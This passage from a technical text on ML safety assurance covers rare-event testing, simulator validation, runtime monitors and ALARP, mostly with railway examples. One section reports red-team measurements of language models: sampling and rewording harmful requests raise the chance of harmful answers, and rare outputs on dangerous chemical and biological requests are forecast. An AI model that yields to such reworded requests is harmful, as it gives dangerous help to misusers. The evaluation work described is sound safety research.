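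The number of crashes in such a search can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because the search doesn't draw its runs from the operational profile. If the truck crashes in 300 of 1,000 runs, this mainly shows that the search works well. For the same reason, an assessor can't apply the rule of three when 3,000 directed runs produce no crash. The search may also have missed failures, since *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) observes that falsification usually covers a limited part of the failure space. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found studies that report failure rates without any statistical evidence that the rates reflect the real world.

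The likelihood of a failure also matters when deciding what to repair first. Norden and colleagues complain that falsification often returns exotic situations, such as manoeuvres that a human driver could physically perform but almost never would. An engineer who fixes these first may leave a more common failure in place.

### Faster driving tests

In 2023 researchers trained the simulated drivers around a car to attack it at critical moments, leaving uneventful driving out of the training data. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. In 2018 O'Kelly and colleagues had reported a speedup of 2 to 20 times.

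Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used attacking drivers and importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test site. About 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours, gave an estimate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about a thousand times the rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ for human drivers in Michigan. The laps also exposed a bug that left the car stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. The developers fixed the bug.

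One crash every 330 miles is frequent enough that plain simulation would estimate the rate with a 10% error in about 33,000 miles. For an automated car as safe as a human driver, plain simulation would need 33 million miles. The acceleration would matter much more in that case, but Liu and colleagues estimated a crash rate only for Autoware.

### Replacing the perception network with its measured errors

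Simulating a camera is expensive. In the tests by O'Kelly and colleagues, runs with a camera-based car took about 15 times as long as runs without one. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, leave the images out. They test the perception network on a set of labelled images and count how often it gives each answer y when the true state is s:

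P(y, given s) = images of s that the network reads as y / all images of s

In the system model, a random draw from this table replaces the camera and the network. The controller and the vehicle's motion follow known rules, so the whole system becomes a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A computer can then calculate the probability of an accident exactly, no matter how large the network is.

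One of their examples is a network that helps an aircraft steer along a taxiway. It reads the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues make a separate table for each lighting condition. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway whenever the network misreads the heading twice in a row. The probability of leaving the taxiway within ten steps is then 6% in bright light and 81% in the dark. A single table made from equal numbers of bright and dark images would give 45% for both. Their method can also bound the risk when the order of lighting conditions is unknown.

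The model draws a new answer at each step, so it treats successive errors in the same state as independent, but errors on successive camera frames are usually correlated. In bright light, the chance of two misreadings in a row is 0.0875² ≈ 0.8% if the errors are independent, but close to 9% if the second frame is nearly identical to the first. The calculation is exact only for the model, so engineers should check it against recorded image sequences.

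### The gap between simulator and world

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines residual risk as the average failure rate over situations drawn from the real world. A simulator draws them from an estimate of the real world. If the railway's simulator has fog in 0.05% of encounters instead of 0.1%, it will halve the estimated risk from fog, and extra runs will not correct the error. He, Fan and colleagues want developers to prove an upper limit on the failure probability, and to assume the worst reasonable behaviour from people whose reactions they can't predict.

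A comparison with accident records can check part of a simulator. When Liu and colleagues simulated traffic with only human drivers, they got 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, close to the recorded 3.00 × 10⁻⁶, and a similar mix of crash types. This supports their model of how people drive among other people, but is weaker support for their model of how people drive near automated cars. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that recordings of ordinary traffic do not show how people drive near automated cars.

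Engineers can also run the same situations in the simulator and on the road. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine n such pairs with k further simulated runs:

estimate = real average over the pairs + β × (simulated average over the further runs − simulated average over the pairs)

The bracket corrects for pairs that happened to be easier or harder than usual, and β sets the size of the correction. If real and simulated results have a correlation of ρ, the best β multiplies the variance of the real average by:

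1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

A systematic error in the simulator cancels out because it appears in both simulated averages. For a car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 pairs with 781 further simulated runs were as informative as 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator added almost nothing. Luo and colleagues then trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the gain was equivalent to about 12 extra real tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a closely related method to get valid confidence intervals.

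These methods estimate average performance, and Luo and colleagues leave rare failures to later work. Suppose a railway runs 300 encounters both in the simulator and on a test track, and the train stops in time in all of them. By the rule of three, the real train could still fail in up to 1% of encounters that the simulator shows as safe. The 300 track tests would support the same limit without any simulator. To claim a limit of 10⁻⁴, the railway needs other reasons to trust the simulator, such as a close match between real and simulated stopping distances.

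The railway learns more from track tests run in the conditions where the simulator shows most of the risk. After 300 successful stops in real fog, it can put the failure rate in fog below 1%. Because only 0.1% of encounters happen in fog, fog then adds at most 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure rate. These tests don't measure the failure rate in clear weather, which makes up most of the remaining encounters and needs its own evidence.

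### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so every request has its own probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request from the same model, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

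They estimate such probabilities by importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered version of the model. Both versions assign a probability to every text, so the weights can be calculated exactly. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 95% of plain samples of 500 answers would contain no harmful answer. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check against the 10,000 answers they drew by plain sampling. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

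Harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change how likely a model is to fail. For one model, the probability of failure on one request was about one in a million, but it was 19% after the request was reworded. An operator therefore has to know about the worst of the requests users will send, most of which nobody has tested.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst requests in a small sample. They measure the probability of the unwanted output for each request and fit a curve to the ten highest values. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, the curve is:

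−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᶜ

The constants C and c come from the fit. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4, and if the curve holds, it will halve again with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Number of requests | Highest probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
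| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | forecast |

In this example, no tested request would produce the output more than once in 10,000 answers, but among a million requests, at least one would probably produce it about a third of the time. Many low probabilities can also add up, even if no single request is likely to produce the output.

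Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across sample sizes, they report that 72% were within a factor of ten and that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the measurements.

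For most of these tests, the unwanted output was one specific sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, any answer that contained a key term counted as unwanted. Its predictions about whether the worst request would produce such an answer more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, although people trying to misuse a model will adapt their requests to its answers. They also checked the curve over at most three orders of magnitude, while an operator who tests 1,000 requests and then receives a billion has to extrapolate over six.

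## Runtime monitors and the risk they leave

A model that has passed every test and simulation will still make some mistakes in service. A *runtime monitor* rejects inputs or outputs that look unsafe while the system is running, so that the train can slow down or stop before a mistake causes harm. Monitors also make mistakes, so engineers have to measure both the errors a monitor lets through and the correct answers it discards.

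### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three kinds:

- A *domain monitor* checks whether the system is inside its operating domain, for example by comparing the train's speed and the visibility with written limits. Engineers can verify such rules by ordinary methods, but the rules often need sensors other than the camera.
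- A *novelty monitor* rejects inputs that differ too much from the training data, such as a picture far darker than any of the training pictures. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.
- An *error monitor* tries to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. It may use the values inside the network, the model's confidence score, or inconsistencies such as an obstacle that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next.

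Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, also covers the model's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an answer when the internal features the model normally relies on are absent, even if the image looks normal and the model's confidence score is high.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

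Novelty monitors are based on the assumption that a model works well on familiar inputs and badly on others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is only partly true. One classifier in the paper got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, though these are the most familiar inputs it could receive. Moderately brightening the test images lowered its accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejects the brightened images as unfamiliar will discard four correct answers for every wrong one, while a monitor that accepts them will let through an error rate of 20%.

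They knew where each image came from, so they could also simulate a perfect novelty monitor. They tested it with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. Some sets showed things outside the model's classes, so every answer was wrong. Even on those sets, the perfect monitor typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because it accepted the model's mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered to cause errors.

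In service, a novelty monitor could catch a much smaller share of errors, because the share depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on all unfamiliar ones. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect novelty monitor catches 95% of the errors. If 1% are unfamiliar, it catches 17%.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. If every error is equally serious, they are:

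safety gain = wrong answers rejected / all inputs
residual hazard = wrong answers accepted / all inputs
availability cost = right answers rejected / all inputs

The monitor either rejects or accepts each wrong answer, so:

safety gain + residual hazard = hazard without the monitor

Suppose a railway runs its camera and a monitor on 10,000 labelled images, with these invented results.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects | Total |
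|---|---|---|---|
| Camera right | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Camera wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 9,360 | 640 | 10,000 |

The safety gain is 0.015 and the residual hazard 0.005, which add up to the camera's error rate of 0.02. The availability cost is 0.049. Of the answers the monitor accepts, 0.53% are wrong, compared with 2% of all answers. Rejecting 640 images at random would have caught only about 13 of the 200 errors. The comparison with random rejection matters because any monitor can reach a high safety gain by rejecting nearly everything. The residual hazard is a measured rate, so it also needs a confidence bound. If the images are independent, 50 accepted errors in 10,000 give a 95% upper bound of 0.63%.

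The identity is a quick check on published results. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares five monitors for a car's object detector. Because the detector was the same, gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475. Either the monitors ran on different images or some of the figures are wrong. Two of the learned monitors improved safety no more than one that rejected images at random. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, which explains its decisions with readable rules, caught none of the detector's misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car. They attribute the monitor's low gain to having already restricted the detector to conditions in which it works reliably.

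Errors are rarely equally serious, so the general version of the measures assigns each outcome a safety score. The gain is the monitored system's score minus the unmonitored system's, and the residual hazard is a perfect model's score minus the monitored system's. The monitored system's score cancels when the two are added, so the identity still holds.

How good a monitor looks can depend on how it is scored. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car with automatic braking, adding faults such as smoke and sun flare to the camera images. When they counted the detector's errors, the monitor removed three quarters of the hazard at an availability cost of 0.065. When they counted accidents, it prevented only half of them, and the availability cost was 0.80. Each alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a few false alarms eliminated most of the driving time.

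### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They made 12,212 synthetic images with Google Earth Studio and, before training, dropped all but the 7,868 that lay inside the operating domain they had defined. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or placed its box too inaccurately.

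The monitors worked in series. The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. The novelty monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training data. During training, the error monitor recorded values from the network's last layer for correct detections and enclosed them in a set of boxes. In the test, it rejected any detection whose values fell outside every box.

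The last column of the table follows from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Domain and error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

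Together the monitors rejected 48% of the images that the network got wrong and lowered availability by about 0.3. They rejected 41% of all images, and random rejection at that rate would have caught 41% of the errors. An answer that passed all three monitors was therefore only slightly more reliable than an unmonitored one. The error monitor was the most selective and caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Adding the novelty monitor to the other two rejected another 13% of the images without making the accepted answers more reliable.

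A novelty monitor should do better when the images are unusual. In a second test, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the same images, each at three strengths. They left out the domain monitor because corrupting an image does not change the aircraft's recorded position. These are the results at medium strength, as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Novelty monitor rejects | Wrong, but novelty monitor accepts | Wrong, but error monitor accepts |
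|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45% | 98% | 0.5% | 32% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Fog | 26% | 79% | 6% | 20% |
| Frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 33% | 33% |
| Noise | 60% | 100% | 0% | 56% |

The novelty monitor eliminated the hazard only where it rejected every image, including those the network got right. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions are rare. Frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the monitor rejected no more images than it did without corruption, presumably because this blur hardly changes the four properties it measures.

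With noise, the error monitor did worse than random rejection. It checks the values behind each detection, so it probably has nothing to check when noise makes the network miss the runway. A railway's error monitor could have the same weakness, since the most dangerous error on a railway is also a missed detection.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement one another, but the availability of systems that use them is still too low for safety-critical use. An aircraft can tolerate losing a single image, because another follows immediately. But successive images are similar, so a monitor that rejects one will probably reject the next few.

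### An error probability for the present conditions

A monitor that only accepts or rejects gives the rest of the system little to work with. An *uncertainty wrapper*, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, instead attaches an error probability to each answer. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, describe how to build one:

1. Engineers list factors that affect the quality of the input, such as rain or darkness.
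2. An algorithm builds a decision tree that uses these factors to divide the operating domain into groups of cases with similar error rates.
3. Engineers run the model on separate calibration data and count its errors in each group.
4. They give each group an upper confidence bound on its error rate and remove groups with too few cases.

For the railway camera, a simple tree might have three groups. The counts are invented.

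| Condition | Calibration obstacles | Missed | Measured miss rate | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Night | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 1.4% |
| Fog | 200 | 20 | 10% | 16% |

The train could run at full speed when the bound is 0.2%, slow down at 1.4% and stop relying on the camera at 16%. A small group can never have a low bound. Even with no misses among 200 obstacles, the bound would be 2.3%.

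The wrapper also estimates the probability that the system is outside its operating domain, for instance from its GPS position. If that probability is 3% at night and the engineers assume the camera always fails outside the domain, the total becomes 1 − (1 − 0.014) × (1 − 0.03) = 4.4%.

Jöckel and colleagues tested wrappers on small neural networks that identify types of blood cell. They calibrated the wrappers at 99% confidence on 2.3 million measurements, and for lymphocytes, the one broad cell type, the wrappers very rarely understated the error rate. But the measurements came from only 33 donors. If the bounds were calculated as though each measurement were an independent trial, they are too narrow for a new patient.

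Engineers can read the tree and check whether it makes sense, which they can't do with a neural network. But every case in a group gets the same number, so on a clear day a person in a dark coat on dark ballast gets the same 0.2% as everyone else.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control works in the opposite direction. The engineer chooses an acceptable expected loss α, and the method finds a setting of the model that achieves it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume a setting λ that makes the model more cautious as it rises, and a loss of at most B per input. With n calibration examples, the rule is to choose the smallest λ for which:

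(total loss on the n examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added B stands for the next input, on which the rule assumes the worst possible loss.

Suppose the railway wants its camera to miss at most 1% of obstacles and has 1,999 calibration obstacles. Each miss counts as a loss of 1, so with k misses the rule requires (k + 1)/2,000 ≤ 0.01, which allows at most 19 misses. The railway lowers the score at which the camera reports an obstacle until the camera misses no more than 19 of the 1,999. The method does not limit the resulting false alarms.

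Even if the model makes no errors, the rule needs at least B/α − 1 examples. For a miss rate of 0.1%, that is 999 obstacles, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. The number is smaller because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the railway might have collected, so the threshold from any one set may give a miss rate above α. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to images of gut polyps, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Nearly half the splits therefore probably exceeded 10%, although some of the spread comes from checking on a limited number of images.

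The guarantee is also an average over inputs. If 5% of obstacles appear in fog, a camera that misses 20% of those and no others still meets the 1% target. An uncertainty wrapper with a separate group for fog would show the higher miss rate there.

Conformal risk control's original guarantee requires that the loss never rise as the model becomes more cautious. Missed obstacles meet this condition, but total harm does not, because a more cautious train makes more unnecessary emergency stops. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to losses that violate the condition if the chosen setting is stable, which roughly means that adding or removing one example hardly changes the result.

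### What distribution shift does to the guarantee

Conformal methods assume that the calibration examples and the new input are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if they are all drawn independently from one operational profile, but not if the calibration pictures were taken in summer and the new one in winter.

In the earlier test example, 90% of the test pictures showed clear days, 8% night and 2% fog, while the shares in service were 60%, 35% and 5%. The *total variation distance* between these distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.30. If the calibration examples are independent of the new input, the expected loss can exceed α by at most B times this distance, so a 1% guarantee becomes a 31% guarantee. The real increase is usually much smaller. In that example, the miss rate rose from 0.37% to 0.91%.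 The bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues publish for arbitrary shifts adds up the distances for all calibration examples, so with 1,999 of them it would far exceed 100% and be useless here.

If the railway knows the new shares, it can restore the guarantee by giving each night example a weight of 35/8, each fog example 5/2 and each clear one 60/90. This works only if the mix of conditions has changed but the obstacles within each condition have not. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, instead use unlabelled data from the new conditions, for models that return a list of possible answers. In tests on standard image collections, their method reduced the harm from the shift but made the lists longer.

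An uncertainty wrapper is less affected by a change in the mix of conditions, because its bound for fog, for example, stays valid when fog becomes more common. But a change within a group, such as a new design of safety clothing, invalidates the wrapper's bound too.

### Including the monitor in the safety calculation

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine test results and monitors in one formula:

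P(failure without a warning) ≤ f × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g)

Here f is an upper bound on the model's failure rate in tests, o is the probability of use outside the operating domain, d is a lower bound on the share of failures that the monitor detects, and g is the share of out-of-domain use that the system detects. The formula assumes that the model always fails outside its domain.

Their example is a car that must recognise German stop signs and may miss no more than 0.2% of them without a warning. Each row of the table adds one consideration to those above it.

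| Consideration | Highest failure rate allowed in tests |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% |
| The car is outside the domain 0.05% of the time | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of failures | 0.21% |
| A GPS check detects 49.5% of out-of-domain use | 0.25% |
| One test label in 1,000 is wrong | 0.15% |

The monitor in this example caught 85 of 200 failures (42.5%), but Kläs and colleagues count only 30% because they require 99.99% confidence. A small rate of labelling errors then cancels the benefit of both safeguards.

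They count no risk reduction from advanced novelty monitors because no test set can represent everything outside the domain, but they still recommend them as a last line of defence. They can count risk reduction from the GPS check because engineers can estimate how often cars cross the border and how reliably GPS detects the crossing.

### The fallback

Rejecting an answer prevents harm only if the system has something safer to do. Kläs and colleagues list these options: slowing down, asking the driver to take over, stopping in a safe place, or switching to a simpler algorithm that engineers have proved safe. If the simpler algorithm uses the same camera as the model, both may fail on the same inputs, just as redundant channels can fail together.

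In the example with 10,000 images, suppose each undetected error hurts 0.01 people on average, and stopping prevents all harm from the errors the monitor catches. Without the monitor, 200 errors hurt two people. With it, the 50 accepted errors hurt 0.5 people, but each of the 640 rejections causes an emergency stop. If a stop hurts 0.001 people on average, the total falls to 0.5 + 0.64 = 1.14, but at 0.003 people per stop it rises to 2.42, and passengers would be safer without the monitor. The monitor reduces total harm only if a stop hurts fewer than 150 × 0.01 / 640 = 0.0023 people on average.

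A badly chosen fallback can make a system less safe. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a neural network read signals for a simulated train in a shunting yard. A "shield" used a map of the signals to ignore detections in the wrong place and to stop the train if an expected signal was missing. With the shield alone, 82.8% of 500 runs were safe. Adding a checker that rejected any detection it could not confirm with conventional image processing removed every false detection, but reduced the share of safe runs to 63.0%.

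The checker had also rejected genuine stop signals, and the fallback was to carry on as if the network had detected nothing. If a signal showed "go" and then changed to "stop", the train could keep moving on the earlier permission. With neither safeguard, every run was safe only because the train halted at the first stop signal the network wrongly reported, so it hardly moved.

For some systems, no fallback is safe. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. The monitor rejects doubtful landing zones, and if none are left, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they judged each zone separately, but only a third when they judged where the drone would finally land, because rejecting a good zone may leave no other safe place. On some images, the monitor reduced safety.

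The fallback also has to start in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a threshold, a response and a deadline for every condition that a robot's monitors check. A train at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in three seconds, so a monitor that waits three seconds for confirmation adds 83 metres to a stopping distance of about 390 metres. *RESCUE* (2026) tests robot monitors together with the action that each alarm triggers. It returns the robot to its state at the time of the alarm and measures whether the robot can still recover.

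### After a change of model

Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's test results are valid only for the model and operating domain used in the test. A perfect error monitor rejects exactly the inputs that its model gets wrong, so retraining the model changes what the monitor should reject.

Suppose a camera misses 100 obstacles in a test and its monitor catches 60 of them, leaving 40 undetected. The railway retrains the camera and halves its misses to 50, but the monitor had already caught all 50 that the camera no longer misses. The monitor now catches 10 of the remaining 50, so 40 still go undetected. An engineer who applied the old catch rate of 60% to the new camera would expect only 20 undetected obstacles.

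## Choosing safeguards and justifying the choice

A monitor is one of several ways to deal with a model's remaining errors. A railway can also retrain its vision model, lower the speed limit, close the line in fog or have a person check the camera images. Every option costs money, and most delay trains that could have run safely. The railway has to choose a combination and explain to a regulator why it did not do more.

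### The usual order of preference

Standards for machinery and medical devices rank safeguards in the same order. Engineers first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and use warnings, instructions and training only for the remaining risk. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets out nearly the same order for high-risk systems. Measures earlier in the order depend on fewer things going right at the moment of danger. At a railway crossing, for example, a bridge protects people whenever they cross, while a barrier has to come down and a warning sign has to be read and obeyed.

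Safeguards for an ML component are hard to assign to just one of these steps. For example, narrowing the operating domain can belong to any of them, depending on how the railway enforces the limit. If the railway uses the camera only in lit tunnels, where fog can't reach it, the design itself is safer. If a visibility sensor stops the trains in fog, the limit is a protective measure that fails whenever the sensor does. If the rule book forbids sending trains out in fog, the limit depends on the dispatcher's judgement.

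Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), discusses limits of this kind. Where no monitor can tell whether an image is too dark, an operator may be able to install more lamps. An operator can also limit the model's authority. If a valve physically cannot open beyond a safe flow rate, no model output can make the flow too high. But Adelard points out that a random number generator would be equally safe behind such a valve, so the operator still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller.

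Retraining is a design change, but it is less dependable than its place in the order suggests because it can introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. A lower speed limit is more dependable because its effect follows from physics. Halving a train's speed from 100 km/h to 50 km/h cuts its stopping distance from about 390 metres to about 96, whichever version of the camera software it runs.

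### The share of errors each safeguard removes

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces a failure from its origin to the accident. A gap in the training data, for example, leaves the model with a weakness. An unusual input then triggers an error, which becomes dangerous if nothing else in the system compensates for it. Design measures, such as collecting better training data, make the weakness less likely, while measures that work during operation, such as a monitor, stop errors from causing harm.

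Burton rates an operation-time measure by the share of hazardous errors that it catches, and does so separately for each class of error. If class k produces eₖ errors and the measure catches a share cₖ of them:

remaining hazardous errors = Σ eₖ × (1 − cₖ)

Suppose the railway adds a filter that compares successive frames. These invented figures are for 10,000 obstacles.

| Error | Number | Share caught | Remaining |
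|---|---|---|---|
| Camera loses the obstacle for a few frames | 80 | 95% | 4 |
| Camera never detects the obstacle | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 78% | 22 |

If retraining halves the brief losses, the camera makes 40% fewer errors, but the remaining hazardous errors fall only from 22 to 20. If it instead halves the number of obstacles the camera never detects, total errors fall by only 10%, but the remaining hazardous errors fall from 22 to 13. The railway should therefore direct its retraining at the errors that its other safeguards can't catch.

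Burton applies the same reasoning to a pedestrian detector. Plausibility checks can remove many false alarms, but finding a missed pedestrian may require another sensor, and some errors cannot be remedied during operation. Developers with a good filter for false alarms can therefore tune the model to report more objects and miss fewer people. Burton gives no measured catch rates, and calls the step from such evidence to the real failure rate a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible.

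### Multiplying risk-reduction factors

Chemical engineers combine safeguards by layers-of-protection analysis. They start with the frequency f of an event that could lead to an accident, and multiply it by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed:

accident frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The *risk-reduction factor* of a safeguard is 1/p, where p is the probability that it misses a hazardous error. A safeguard that catches 90% of hazardous errors has p = 0.1, so its factor is 10.

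Suppose a camera misses two dangerous obstacles a year. A monitor catches 75% of these misses, which reduces them by a factor of 4, and a remote reviewer who watches the same pictures catches 90%, a factor of 10. Multiplying the factors gives a combined factor of 40, or one undetected obstacle in 20 years. But the reviewer, like the radiologist in the lung-scan example, may do worse on the cases that earlier checks missed. If the reviewer catches only half of the misses that get past the monitor, the combined factor is 8 and the railway should expect an undetected obstacle every four years.

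As with redundant channels, analysts may multiply the factors only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the original event. A monitor that reads the camera network's internal values would rarely meet this condition. Adelard warns that such a monitor shares many of the network's problems. It also warns against treating a model's confidence score as a probability in reliability calculations, so a score of 0.9 doesn't justify a factor of 10.

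### Evidence on human review

Tables for layers-of-protection analysis commonly give a risk reduction factor of 10 to a trained operator who has a clear alarm and enough time to respond. Experiments with people who check AI outputs support much lower factors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists graded correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. As a safeguard against wrong suggestions, these reviewers would have risk-reduction factors of 1.25 and 1.8. The researchers had planted the wrong suggestions, so the images were not ones that a real model had found difficult. Reviewers may catch even fewer of a real model's mistakes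 if the images that are hard for the model are also hard for them.

Human review works better when people are good at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. In one task, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Adding a person cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 10%, a factor of 2.7. In another task, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so human review made the AI's results worse.

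Adelard considers human approval of all decisions, or of key ones, the most realistic arrangement for AI in nuclear plants. It wants operators to be able to do the task themselves, and systems to keep logs so that operators can investigate doubtful results. It also describes the reverse arrangement, in which the operator decides first and the AI raises an alarm if its answer differs. This keeps the operator's judgement independent, but operators who come to rely on the alarm may lose their skills.

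Adelard lists these as requirements but does not measure how many errors they prevent. A railway can test its own reviewers by inserting recorded pictures of obstacles into the live feed and counting how many they report. It should insert them rarely, because a reviewer who sees an obstacle every ten minutes will be more alert than one who sees two a year.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The employer compares the risk that a safeguard would remove with the sacrifice it requires, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes as money, time or trouble. ONR ignores whether a company can afford the safeguard, so a small company has to meet the same standard as a large one.

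The comparison deliberately favours safety. The employer has to adopt the safeguard unless the sacrifice is *grossly disproportionate* to the benefit. Expressed in money, a safeguard is required if:

cost < D × value of the harm it prevents

In plain cost-benefit analysis, D is 1. Under ALARP it is higher, but no law sets its value. In evidence to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggested a D of 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public.

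One reason for a high D is that the company pays for a safeguard while other people bear the risk. Another is that estimates of rare accidents may be too low. The main argument against a high D is that money spent on a small risk is not available for a larger one. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that the nuclear industry has become too cautious. One of its examples is a target of 0.02 millisieverts for public radiation exposure from nuclear sites, while the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

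The gross disproportion test is also in dispute. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 judgment of the UK's highest court that called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025 a government taskforce proposed replacing it with a requirement of proportionality. In March 2026 the UK government said it would define gross disproportion in legislation for the nuclear industry and intended to finalise the change by the end of the year.

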